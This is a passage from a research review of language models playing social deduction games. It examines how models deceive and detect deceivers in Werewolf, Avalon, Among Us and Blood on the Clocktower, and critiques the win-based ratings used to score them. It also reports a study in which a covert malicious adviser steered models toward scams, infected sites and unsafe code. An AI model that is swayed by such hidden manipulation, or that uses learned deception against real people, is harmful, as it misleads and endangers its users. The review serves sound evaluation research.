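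Wu and colleagues compared models with people more systematically, though outside a game. In short scenarios about finance, real estate and medicine, they varied how trustworthy an adviser was and what the adviser would earn. GPT-4o's judgments of the advice correlated with people's at 0.94. But when GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B judged products from 300 real sponsorship messages on YouTube, their answers correlated with those of a rational model at less than 0.2. Reminding the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives usually raised the correlation, but never above 0.31.

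The models also followed the rational model more closely on short messages than on long ones. A Werewolf transcript is long, and although the rules state what each role gains, they do not reveal who holds which role. Models that can discount a biased adviser in a short scenario may therefore fail to do so in a game. However, these tests included only models from 2024 and early 2025.

### Choosing between two accusers

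Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced Mafia to a single decision in a version called Mini-Mafia, which has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. On the first night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and vote once. In practice, the surviving villager usually has to decide whether to believe the detective's accusation or the mafioso's counter-accusation.

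In one printed game transcript, Diana says she investigated Bob and he is the mafioso. Bob replies that her claim is suspiciously convenient and asks why a detective would reveal herself so soon. Alice, a villager, can answer his question by considering the players' incentives. The town has one vote left, so a detective who has found the mafioso gains nothing by waiting. Bob also never reports an investigation of his own, although a real detective would have strong reason to do so when falsely accused.

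Alice, played by Claude Sonnet 4, says that Bob seems defensive and leans toward believing Diana, but then votes against Diana. Overall, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 50.6% of the time as the villager, no better than guessing, while Grok 3 Mini was right 85.7% of the time. All ten models in the test date from 2025 or earlier.

To separate the listener's ability from the speakers', Costa and Vicente fitted a formula to 14,000 games:

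logit(p) = v × (m − d)

Here p is the mafioso's probability of winning and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The value m represents how well the mafioso deceives, d represents how well the detective passes on the truth, and v represents how strongly the villager responds to the difference between m and d. If v is 0, the villager's vote is random. The formula was fairly accurate in predicting the results of combinations left out of the fitting.

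A high v still doesn't show which skill produced it. The best detectives, played by GPT-5 Mini, revealed their finding in the first round 99.8% of the time, and most mafiosi responded by accusing the detective in return. A villager who always believed the first player to report an investigation would probably do very well without considering anyone's motives.

Detectives and mafiosi also won more often when they spoke last, by 7.1 and 6.0 percentage points over their overall win rates. The order was random, so the villager could not infer roles from it. But the last speaker can answer the other's argument, so some of the effect may come from what the players said.

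Alice's vote suggests that a model can hold a reasonable view of a speaker and still act against it. Newer models show a similar gap in other tasks. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, an adviser that secretly wanted them to choose a scam, an infected website or unsafe code. The models' success rate fell by an average of 41 percentage points. Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate the advised action, every model's average rating of malicious advice was negative, meaning harmful.

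### Telling lies from honest statements

*WOLF* (December 2025) tests how well players detect deception in eight-player games of Werewolf. After each statement, the speaker privately reports whether it was deceptive, and every other player gives a verdict and a suspicion score. Agarwal and colleagues report 7,320 statements but do not name the model that played. When listeners called a statement deceptive, they were right 71% to 73% of the time (precision), but only about 52% of all their verdicts were correct (accuracy).

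Both figures can be true because speakers labeled about 70% of their statements deceptive. The table uses 100 hypothetical statements with rates close to the published ones.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener says deceptive | 34 | 13 | 47 |
| Listener says honest | 36 | 17 | 53 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The listener flags 47 statements as deceptive, and 34 of them are, which gives a precision of 72%. This precision is not a sign of skill, because flagging 47 statements at random would have caught about 33 lies. The listener also judges 17 honest statements correctly, which brings its accuracy to 51%, but calling every statement deceptive would have been right 70% of the time.

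The published verdict counts give 77% precision and 57% accuracy, somewhat better than the percentages reported with them. But 72% of the statements in those counts were deceptive, so always answering "deceptive" would have given 72% accuracy. The suspicion scores were only slightly informative, since a random deceptive statement drew more suspicion than a random honest one about 55% to 58% of the time.

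The speakers' own labels are a weak standard of truth. Villagers called 107 of their 150 statements deceptive (71%) and wolves 56 of 74 (76%). Wolves were thus only about 1.06 times as likely as villagers to call a statement deceptive, so an admission of deceit is weak evidence that the speaker is a wolf. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers counted hedging and cautious omissions as deceptive, though listeners may reasonably have considered them honest. Asking models to assess themselves may also have encouraged them to describe ordinary tact as strategy. Mittal's Jester experiment, which reuses *WOLF*'s engine, kept these self-reports.

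Even the rate of deception is unclear. According to the abstract, wolves deceived in 31% of their turns, not 76%, while a separate breakdown by type labels 284 of 710 statements (40%) deceptive. In that breakdown, listeners flagged 40% of fabrications, 51% of honest statements and 58% of omissions. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that omissions go undetected more often than fabrications, though only 28 statements were fabrications.

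Listeners got better at identifying wolves as the game went on. Average suspicion of wolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% by the end, while suspicion of villagers stayed around 45%. Suspicion of the seer fell from 57% to 49% after the seer revealed a finding. These changes are consistent with listeners responding to information, though the votes and deaths that accumulate during a game may also have contributed.

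### Remembering earlier games

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, an April 2026 study of 188 games of Avalon, Ellawela gave language models a chance to learn each other's habits, as people who play together often do. Copies of GPT-5.1 filled every seat. In the main series, five players called Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve played 50 games, with new random roles each time. After each game, the program revealed everyone's role, and the players wrote notes on themselves and one another that they could read in later games.

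The notes described the same player differently depending on their role. "Straightforward" appeared 27 times for Bob after playing Good and never after playing Evil. For Alice, it appeared 28 times after Good and once after Evil. "Subtle" was less consistent, appearing 12 times for Bob as Good and 16 as Evil, but 6 times for Alice as Good and 3 as Evil.

These counts cannot show that the players recognized tells, because the players wrote their descriptions after learning the roles. A player who has just learned that Bob was Evil is unlikely to call him straightforward, however he behaved. Ellawela refers to catalogues of "tells", but the published counts cover only descriptive words. The players were also copies of one model, so any lasting difference between Alice and Eve had to come from their names, their memories or luck.

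Reputation still seems to have affected play. Ellawela counted favorable words in the notes from the first 20 games and compared the two players with the most against the two with the fewest. In the remaining games, the first pair joined approved teams 46% more often than the second (150 times versus 103). Excluding the times leaders chose themselves, the difference was 38%. With only two players in each group, the difference could have other explanations, such as the roles they happened to draw.

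Remembering a tell is cue reading, even when the tell is specific to one person. If Bob really spoke less plainly whenever he was Evil, his manner would be useful evidence. But trusting Alice because she was Good in earlier games is a mistake, since the roles are redrawn each game. These two uses of memory are easy to confuse here because players who were Good more often in the first 20 games would tend to be described more favorably.

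Some remarks show strategic inference. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had drawn an Evil role this time. Eve then suggested a new pair instead of the usual trusted players. This exchange reflects the idea that a good reputation is most useful to a player who is hiding an Evil role. The players therefore expressed both strategic inference and behavioral cue reading, at least in words, but Ellawela did not test whether such warnings led to better teams.

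Within a single game, Evil players can build trust by letting early quests succeed. They did so in 9 of 12 five-player games when GPT-5.1 reasoned at medium or high effort, compared with 27 of the other 76 at low effort. This strategy would easily fool Good players who treat an early success as proof of loyalty.

Memory may have helped Good overall. Across matched sets of 60 games with five to ten players, Evil won 67% of games with memory and 80% without it. Memory linked the games, so they were not independent, and even if they had been, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Evil players also kept their memories, so the win rates cannot show whether remembered tells helped anyone find a deceiver.

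## Does winning show that a model detects deceivers?

In Among Us, crewmates can win by finishing their tasks and impostors can win by killing quickly, so a victory for either side doesn't show that anyone detected or misled anyone. The result of a vote doesn't show this either, because it also depends on how well players coordinate. Suppose seven players remain in a game of Werewolf, two of them wolves. Two villagers vote for the same wolf, while the other three each vote for a different innocent player. The wolves add their votes to one of those innocent players, who is eliminated by three votes to two. If the three mistaken villagers had followed the two who were right, the village would have eliminated a wolf, even though nobody's private judgment would have been better.

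A win can therefore come from detection, persuasion, survival, voting as a bloc or an opponent's mistakes. Researchers nevertheless build ratings from wins and treat them as measures of a single skill. Milkowski and Weninger, for example, cite a rating called "Deception Elo" as evidence that reasoning models often deceive well but lag at detecting deception. An Elo rating goes up with each win, and by more if the opponent was strong, but it doesn't show how the player won.

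### Asking crewmates what they believe

In a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) tested what such ratings measure. The thesis introduces AmongUs-X, a text version of Among Us with 14 rooms, four or five crewmates and one or two impostors. Mirakhor ran 8,718 games with 21 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 1,920 games, one model played every role (self-play). In the other 6,798, one model played all the crewmates and another played the impostors (cross-play). GPT-5.4 took part only in self-play because of its cost.

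Each meeting has three rounds of discussion and then a vote. Before anyone speaks, and again just before the vote, every living player states the probability that each of the others is an impostor. Mirakhor derives eight measures from these probabilities and the game record. The two most important are detection skill for crewmates and deceptive efficacy for impostors.

detection skill = 1 − average of (belief − truth)²

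Here the belief is the stated probability that another player is an impostor, the truth is 1 for an impostor and 0 for a crewmate, and the average is over all the other players. In a game with four crewmates and one impostor, a crewmate who gives the impostor 70% and the three others 10% each scores 0.97. A crewmate who knows nothing and gives each of them 25% scores 0.81, so a high score can be close to what guessing would get.

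deceptive efficacy = average of (belief before the meeting − belief after it)

This time the belief is the probability a crewmate assigns to a particular impostor being guilty, and the average is over the crewmates. If two crewmates raise their suspicion from 30% to 40% and from 50% to 60%, the impostor scores −0.10. A positive score means that the crewmates became less suspicious during the meeting.

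### What the ratings track

Mirakhor rated each model separately as crewmate and as impostor by its log odds of winning in cross-play, then refitted the ratings with two standard methods that account for opponents' strength. The table gives each rating's correlation with three of the measures across 20 models.

| Rating | Crewmates' detection skill | Impostors' deceptive efficacy | Impostors' kills and survival |
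|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of winning | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| TrueSkill | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Mirakhor concludes that ratings based on wins reflect how well a model detects deception but not how well it deceives. The first row supports this well, but the other two don't. With only 20 models, the gap between 0.44 and 0.19 could easily be due to chance.

The adjustment for opponents matters because the models did not all face the same ones. Mirakhor ran 74 of the 380 possible pairings of a crewmate model with an impostor model. A model that happened to face clumsy impostors would win more often and identify them more accurately, which could account for part of the 0.81.

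The log-odds rating for winning as a crewmate correlated just as strongly (0.83) with how far the crewmates' intended votes converged on one target as it did with detection. Crewmates who are right tend to agree, and agreeing lets them eject someone, so these correlations can't show how much detection and agreement each contributed to winning.

For impostors, the measure that most closely matched wins combines the share of crewmates killed with how long the impostor lasted. As in the Minecraft version of the game, the rules make some correlation between kills and wins inevitable.

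### Did talking make the impostors look guiltier?

In self-play, each of the 21 models had a negative average deceptive efficacy, ranging from −0.005 to −0.167. Crewmates typically ended a meeting more suspicious of the impostor than when it began. Mirakhor concludes that impostors won a third of these games without deceiving anyone.

A negative average can conceal individual successes, and an impostor's lies can work even when the score for that meeting is negative. The score covers everything that happens in the meeting, including what the crewmates tell one another. If suspicion would have risen by 20 percentage points had the impostor stayed silent, but rose by only 5 because it lied, the lies worked and the score is still negative. Measuring the effect of the impostor's own words would require comparing the meeting with a version of it in which the impostor said nothing.

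The game program also helps impostors deceive and crewmates detect deception. It gives each impostor a false alibi and a menu of lies, and it rejects statements that would expose the impostor. With this filter on, the share of impostors' statements that contained a deceptive alibi rose from 18% to 55%. The program also checks claims about locations against its record of where everyone was, and it can add "LIE DETECTED" to the listeners' prompts. Some of the crewmates' suspicion may therefore come from the program rather than from their own judgment.

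Self-play adds another complication, because the impostor's listeners are copies of the same model. Across the 21 models, detection skill and deceptive efficacy had a correlation of −0.75, which Mirakhor interprets as a trade-off between the two abilities. However, the crewmates' beliefs determine both numbers. Perceptive crewmates raise the model's detection score, and their growing suspicion of the impostor lowers the model's deception score. A model that deceives well could therefore get a low deception score because its copies are hard to fool.

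The same problem affects a result that seems to support using win rates as a measure. In self-play, impostors' wins correlated with deceptive efficacy at 0.65, although the text of the thesis describes the relationship as essentially flat. Weak crewmates would produce this correlation even if no impostor deceived well, because they become less suspicious and lose more games.

### How good were the crewmates' beliefs?

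The next table compares the crewmates' detection scores in self-play with a baseline. The baseline gives every player the same probability of being an impostor, equal to the actual share of impostors among the players the crewmates judged.

| Game | Same probability for everyone | Models' detection skill | Games won by crewmates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.82 | 0.87 | 94% |
| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.84 | 0.88 | 92% |
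| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.77 | 0.75 | 46% |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.78 | 0.78 | 65% |

The models did somewhat better than this baseline with one impostor but no better with two, even though the crewmates won the larger game almost two-thirds of the time. Mirakhor's statement that "detection is solved" therefore does not hold for the harder games.

The crewmates may often have suspected the right player even though they scored only at the baseline. Most of the probabilities they stated were close to 0 or 1, and the formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so being too sure about the wrong players could have cancelled out the gains from correct suspicions.

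Mirakhor checked for such overconfidence by measuring calibration. When a well-calibrated player gives people a 70% chance of being an impostor, about 70% of them are. In self-play, the stated probabilities were off by 11 percentage points on average. Mirakhor also asked the 11 open-weight models "Is this player the impostor?" and calculated the probability each gave to "Yes" rather than "No" as its next word. These probabilities were off by 27 points.

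The corresponding errors in cross-play were only about 1 point each, and Mirakhor relies on these to argue that the beliefs are trustworthy. But impostors make up 2% to 6% of the players judged in the cross-play calibration data, compared with 27% to 31% in the self-play data. The share should be at least one in five, because a crewmate starts the game with four to six other players, of whom one or two are impostors. When almost everyone judged is innocent, a model can appear very well calibrated by giving every player a near-zero probability of being an impostor.

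The self-play figures are therefore safer to use. Mirakhor attributes the larger errors there to small samples, but the pooled figures rest on more than 78,000 predictions, too many for sampling noise to explain an 11-point error.

### What this means for leaderboards

In 26 of the 37 pairs of models that played both roles against each other, the crewmates won more often whichever model played them. A leaderboard with one number per model can't show this, and would mostly reflect how often each model had played each role. Changing the number of impostors also shifted the crewmates' win rate by far more than most of the differences between models.

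Ranking models by their crewmates' wins in self-play can be misleading, because a low win rate may mean that a model detects deceivers badly or that it deceives well. GPT-5.4's crewmates won 63% of their games, which ranked 19th out of 21, but its detection skill score of 0.82 ranked 10th. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also scored 0.82, and its crewmates won 84%. GPT-5.4's crewmates played against GPT-5.4's impostors, who drew less additional suspicion in meetings than almost any others.

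A more informative leaderboard would rate each role separately, adjust for opponents and report the accuracy of players' beliefs alongside their wins. The same applies to ratings from other games, such as Blood on the Clocktower, which is similar to Werewolf but gives nearly every player a special role.

### Knowing and acting

A model can also identify a deceiver but fail to act on that, so its wins can understate its ability to detect deceivers. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared the information they could read from a model's internal activity, the belief it stated when asked, and the action it chose. Their main experiments used three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) in three games.

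| Game | What the model has to infer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | How often an opponent chooses each of two actions | Chooses one of two actions |
| Kuhn poker (expanded version) | An opponent's card, from 1 to 20 | Checks, bets, calls or folds |
| The Chameleon | Which player doesn't know the secret word, or what the word is | Gives a one-word clue and votes |

The researchers read the internal activity with probes, which are simple formulas that predict the hidden fact from the numbers inside the network just before it acts. They trained each probe on some of the games, with the correct answers supplied, and tested it on others.

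The probes were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs in four of five tasks. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers could not train an ordinary probe and used a cruder method. So a model's answer to "Who do you think it is?" may not reflect all the information it has.

This comparison favors the probes, which were trained on hundreds or thousands of solved games, while the models had to answer without seeing any. A probe might also solve the problem itself instead of reading the model's solution. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by training an equally simple formula on the raw facts of the matrix games. The formula did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which requires little more than counting. On two harder questions, the formula did no better than chance and the probe did much better, so the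 model must have worked out part of the answer. They did not run this control for The Chameleon, the only social deduction game of the three, so it is less clear that the models themselves had worked out who the chameleon was.

The internal beliefs were also fragile. When a model had to decide which of two known types of opponent it was facing, the probes for the larger models were right more than 75% of the time. When each type behaved differently in red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

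As games went on, the models reacted too weakly to new evidence. The researchers compared each change in a model's beliefs with the change that Bayes' rule would require. The correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. A Werewolf player who underreacted in this way would keep suspecting the same person even when later votes pointed to someone else.

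### When a good belief leads to a bad move

The matrix games can test precisely whether a model acts on its beliefs. Suppose action A earns 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B earns 3 and 5. A player who thinks the opponent will choose A 70% of the time should choose A, because it earns 4.8 points on average (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2), compared with 3.6 for B.

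Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned if it had always chosen the best action given its internal belief. Each would have earned more in about 95% of games. That percentage includes even tiny improvements, so the size of the gain is more informative. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect play scores 100, Llama scored 34 but could have scored about 98 by acting on its internal belief.

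Part of the reason was that Llama favored the label A. It often gave the best action a probability above 90% when that action was labeled A, but a much lower probability when it was labeled B. Switching the order of the options did not help, because the preference followed the letter.

The researchers also altered the models' internal activity to push them toward a particular belief. In the matrix games, this moved their choices in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the belief into the prompt affected the models' behavior more but did not reliably increase their earnings.

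In the matrix games, the prompt told the models to reply with only a letter, so they could not reason in writing first. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing, showed little preference for either letter. GPT-5.4 mini, a March 2026 model tested without written reasoning, could have done better by acting on its own stated beliefs in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. The gap between stated beliefs and actions has narrowed considerably in newer models, though a small increase in complexity can widen it again.

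None of these calculations measured votes against a suspected deceiver. The best vote depends on how everyone else will vote, which makes it harder to tell when a player has ignored its own belief. In Mini-Mafia, Claude Sonnet 4 voted against Diana after leaning toward believing her. This looks like the same kind of failure, but it is a single case.

### Finding the deceiver and losing anyway

In The Chameleon, everyone sees a list of possible secret words, and everyone except the chameleon knows which one is correct. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins by escaping the vote or, if caught, by guessing the secret word, so the other players have to recognize one another without making the word obvious.

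One example in Sobotka and colleagues' paper uses a list of historical periods, with "industrial revolution" as the secret word. The four clues are "factory", "innovation", "steam" and "coal". Asked to name the chameleon, the model picks the player who said "innovation". The choice is sensible because that clue would fit several of the periods, while the other three show knowledge of the word. But the chameleon can also work out the exact word from those three clues.

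The same researchers had found this pattern in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025), where language models could identify the chameleon but lost because their clues revealed too much. The Center for Autonomy at UT Austin reported in *Study Shows Strategic Weakness in AI During Deception Games* (2025) that the chameleons guessed the secret word about 87% of the time and the other players won 6% of games, compared with a theoretical baseline of about 23% for minimal cooperation.

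That baseline assumes that four players give clues that reveal nothing. A random accusation would then catch the chameleon one time in four, and a caught chameleon guessing at random from the list of 16 words would be wrong 15 times in 16. The chance of both is 1/4 × 15/16, or about 23%.

A similar calculation gives a rough estimate of how often the models caught the chameleon. If caught chameleons guessed correctly 87% of the time, the other players won only 13% of the games in which they caught one. To win 6% of all games, they must have caught the chameleon in about 46% of them. That is nearly twice the rate of random accusation, so their win rate, which was about a quarter of the baseline, understates how well they detected the chameleon.

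Instructing the models to conceal more had an effect, but the researchers increased concealment further by directly altering the models' internal activity. The models evidently had some ability to withhold information that prompting alone did not bring out.

In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu studied a related game on a much larger scale, with nine models and 90,720 games. Three of the four players receive the same word, and the fourth, the impostor, receives a similar one. The players describe their words and vote. Impostors won between 27.8% and 69.0% of games, depending on the model.

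Models that detected the impostor more accurately tended to get better results (a correlation of 0.61), but with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.17). A player's centrality in the voting network was a better guide to influence, with a correlation of about 0.87 with how efficient the player's coalitions were. Some of that correlation may be built in, since both measures depend on the votes. Influence also doesn't show that a player can detect the impostor, because a central player can lead a coalition to the wrong suspect just as efficiently.

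### Which measures can separate the two skills?

Asking models what they believe about other players removes much of what distorts a win rate, including kills, tasks, voting blocs and clues that give too much away. Agarwal and colleagues partly achieve this by scoring deception and detection separately, as do Kao and colleagues by using an outside detector.

An accurate belief doesn't show how the player arrived at it. If one crewmate suspects the impostor for sounding nervous, and another because only the impostor gained from a false accusation, both can be 80% sure and get the same detection score. Calibration doesn't distinguish them either, because a player who relies on behavioral cues can be well calibrated by knowing how reliable those cues are. Probes have the same limitation, since the information they find inside a model may have come from tone, incentives or both.

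An experimenter can separate the skills by testing whether a player's beliefs change when the incentives change and the behavior does not. In the Werewolf example with Anna and Ben, the experimenter could ask the players about Anna immediately before and after the moderator reveals Ben's role. Her manner stays the same, so a player who judged her only by her hesitation should give the same answer twice, while a player who reasons strategically should change it. AmongUs-X instead asks for players' beliefs before and after a whole discussion, which exposes them to new arguments and new behavior at the same time.

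A model could pass even this test by applying a pattern from old transcripts. To rule that out, the experimenter has to change the rules so that the familiar pattern gives the wrong answer. Mittal did this by adding a third faction that wants to look suspicious.

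## Do stronger models and training improve strategic inference?

Much stronger models than those in Mittal's Jester experiment have since played Blood on the Clocktower. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) ran 386 games in which copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team.

The evil players know one another, and one of them is the Demon, who secretly kills a player every night. Each day the players vote on whom to execute, and the good team wins if it executes the Demon before evil has killed the good players. An execution doesn't normally reveal the dead player's role. Nearly every player has a special power, and some good players receive information about others. This information can be false, so a wrong report doesn't prove that the player who made it is lying.

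### Newer models win more often

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. Patel's ratings put Astra about 430 Elo points ahead. The usual formula converts a gap in ratings into an expected win rate:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A 430-point rating gap corresponds to an expected win rate of 92%, the figure Patel quotes for Astra against Opus 4.6. The ratings also depend on games against other opponents, so the actual record between the two may differ.

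*El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of the results, adds that GPT-5.4, from March, was 580 points behind Astra. That puts it 150 points behind Opus 4.6, with an expected win rate of 30%. Within six months, OpenAI's models had raised their expected win rate against Opus 4.6 to 92%.

According to Blanco, OpenAI's models outperform Anthropic's mainly when playing good, where they are more skeptical of isolated pieces of evidence. The two companies' models perform almost equally well when playing evil. This is consistent with OpenAI's models being better at finding deceivers, though good teams also win by pooling information and voting together.

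An overall rating would hide such a difference. Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, rates Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro almost equally, at 1747 and 1743. Kimi won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo won 88% and 58%. Kimi played only 34 matches and MiMo only 26, so even these differences between the models could be due to chance.

### A Demon who exposes a teammate

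In one of Patel's games, Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon, Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, whose power does not depend on staying alive. Alex privately offered to be the player Harper accused, noting that if Alex were executed, an Undertaker, a good role that learns an executed player's role, might confirm the accusation.

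The good players executed Alex after Harper accused him. The Undertaker announced that Alex had been the Baron, which confirmed Harper's information. Harper became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

Harper's accusation was true, but that alone didn't show that Harper was honest. Evil players know their teammates from the start, so a Demon can name one at least as reliably as an Investigator can. The reason to trust Harper was an assumption about incentives, that a Demon wouldn't want to expose a teammate.

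Suppose the good players thought Harper equally likely to be honest or evil. Suppose also that an honest Investigator would name a real evil player 80% of the time, and an evil impostor would sacrifice a teammate 10% of the time. The confirmed accusation has a likelihood ratio (evil to honest) of 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, so the probability that Harper is evil falls from 50% to 11%. If evil players make this sacrifice 40% of the time, the probability falls only to 33%, and if they make it 80% of the time, it stays at 50%.

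These rates are invented, but they illustrate the mistake. A good player who considered the execution's effect on the evil team would have seen that it hurt them little, because Alex's power did not depend on his survival. The evil team should therefore be quite willing to sacrifice a Baron. The loss of a teammate whose power ends at death would have been better evidence for Harper.

The Undertaker's report convinced the village, not Harper's way of speaking. A player who judged Harper only by manner would have had no reason to respond to that report. The trick works on players who assume that an evil player wouldn't expose a teammate and reason no further. It would also work on a model that had only learned from old games that accurate accusers tend to be good, so the good team's error doesn't prove that Opus 5.5 considered anyone's motives.

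In another game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6. One good player was the Saint, whose execution makes evil win immediately. The village had correctly identified Jules as the Demon, but one of Jules's teammates could secretly become the new Demon if Jules died. She joined the calls to execute Jules and proposed a test, which the Saint accepted: if the game continued afterward, the player claiming to be the Saint had been lying and should be executed next.

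The test was a bad one because the game could continue even if Jules was the Demon. Suppose the village was 80% sure that Jules was the Demon and saw a 30% chance that a teammate could take over. The probability that the game would continue is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. Jules is the Demon in 0.24 of that 0.44, so if the game continued, Jules was still more likely than not the Demon. Even if Jules had been innocent, that would not have shown that the Saint was lying. The good players went wrong because they overlooked a rule, not because they misread someone's tone.

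Alex's private message is good evidence that the deceivers were reasoning about what others would infer. It is weaker evidence that they invented the tactic, since human players have long sacrificed partners to gain trust. The Decoder describes a werewolf doing the same in an earlier benchmark with models such as o3 and o4-mini. That benchmark, Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, also rated each model separately as wolf and as villager.

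Patel picked these games as examples of impressive play, but also writes that the benchmark exposes limits in the models' long-horizon strategy and reasoning. Two successes don't show how often a sacrifice fails or how often good players recognize one. Researchers could count both from the benchmark's website, which has published 538 games with the players' full reasoning, according to Blanco.

### From prompting to training

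Early attempts to improve play changed the prompt but not the model. Recursive contemplation (ReCon), a 2023 system that GRAIL later outplayed as Good, has the model think twice. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which the first pass infers each player's side and the second considers what each player wants others to believe.

Later work trained the models. One Werewolf system used reinforcement learning to choose among actions proposed by a language model. In 2025, Sarkar and colleagues rewarded messages that influenced other players in a game based on Among Us, and MaKTO trained a model on responses collected from Werewolf games. Most of this work used a single game, so it is hard to tell whether the models learned a general skill or habits that suit one set of rules.

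### Training on wins and losses

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on Werewolf, Undercover and Insider, and tested it on three others, The Chameleon, Spyfall and The Resistance. In Undercover, two players have a slightly different word from everyone else, and in Insider, one player secretly knows the word that the others are trying to guess. In Spyfall, a spy doesn't know the location the others share. The Resistance resembles Avalon without special roles.

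Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated turns from 292 games won by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. In reinforcement learning, it played one seat, with frozen copies of the fine-tuned model as teammates and Gemma-3-27B as the opponent. It played each role assignment eight times. Training made its moves in a game more likely if the result was better than the average for that assignment, and less likely if it was worse. The game's rules determined the winner, so no other model had to judge how well anyone played.

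The table gives win rates against Gemma-3-27B when the model filled every seat on its team.

| Qwen3-4B | Training games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33% | 39% |
| Untrained, with a strategy guide by GPT-5 | 42% | 43% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57% | 40% |
| After 180 updates of reinforcement learning | 81% | 54% |
| After 240 updates | 86% | 45% |

The strategy guide, the best prompting method tested, added about 6 percentage points on average, but its effect on the held-out games could be due to chance. Imitation helped only in the games the model had practiced. Reinforcement learning improved results in both the practiced and held-out games, but with more training the model kept improving at the practiced games and got worse at the held-out ones.

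The rise to 54% is also a favorable case, because He and colleagues chose the stopping point that gave the best held-out result. A second run with the same recipe reached 51% and then fell to 38%. Ten runs with a lighter recipe ended at 46% on average, 6 points above the fine-tuned model.

A small trained model outperformed a much larger untrained one only on the games used in training. The trained 1.7-billion-parameter model won 81% of the time on those games, compared with 42% for the untrained 32-billion-parameter model. On games held out of training, the small model won 37% of the time and the larger one 46%.

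### Which skill transferred?

After 180 updates, 110 of Qwen3-4B's 196 held-out wins came in roles that do not involve finding deceivers. It won 52 of 60 games as the spies in The Resistance and 58 of 60 as the Chameleon. The spies had learned to play a fail card on 98% of their missions, up from 64% after fine-tuning. Chameleons that lost the vote guessed the secret word 92% of the time, up from 78%.

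The votes are better evidence of detection. The searching side's share of votes for hidden players rose from 63% to 82% in the training games and from 47% to 64% in the held-out games. Its win rate also rose from 41% to 57% against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played in training, while the hidden side's win rate against the same model stayed at 37.5%. So the searching side learned more than how Gemma sounds when it deceives, but the hidden side seems to have learned tricks that work mainly on Gemma.

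Much of the improvement in voting came from coordination. In Werewolf, the seer disclosed an inspection in 63% of speeches, up from 35%, and the villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, also up from 35%. In one game, the seer reported that Donald was innocent and said it felt suspicious that Kathleen and Laura were pushing to target Shirley. The other three villagers repeated the accusation word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four then voted out Kathleen, who was a wolf.

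This game counts as four correct votes, but only the seer had to judge anyone. Following a claimed seer can be a reasonable strategy if wolves rarely make the same claim, but it can also be a habit that fails once they start making it.

The model's speeches show little sign that it reasoned more about motives. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled 19% of the searchers' speeches as citing specific evidence, compared with 14% after fine-tuning and 22% before any training. He et al. also had Claude label reasoning about what other players knew or intended, but reported no figures for it.

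The skill that transferred most clearly was therefore playing as a team, by sharing information, naming a target and voting together. Testing whether any one player had become better at judging whom to suspect would have required asking the players privately for their suspicions before the discussion, or seating one trained player among untrained ones.

Training also made the deceivers' claims harder to check against the record. After 180 updates, they told known falsehoods in 8% of speeches, down from 13%, but accused players they knew to be innocent in 34%, up from 22%. A listener can check a false statement about a vote against the actual vote, but often has to consider what an accuser gains in order to discount a false accusation.

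### Rewarding correct beliefs

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from training on wins and losses in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. Across six games, training on the final result alone produced unstable scores and no broad improvement. The models were similar in size to Qwen3-4B, but He and colleagues began with examples of winning play and tested whole teams of trained copies. Either difference could help explain He and colleagues' better results, the second because copies of one model can easily align their play.

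When Zhang and colleagues trained a model in one fixed Avalon role at a time, still rewarding only wins, the Assassin was the only one of four roles to improve clearly and steadily. The Assassin's result depends heavily on a single inference, which player is Merlin. The trained model said little during the game and focused on that decision.

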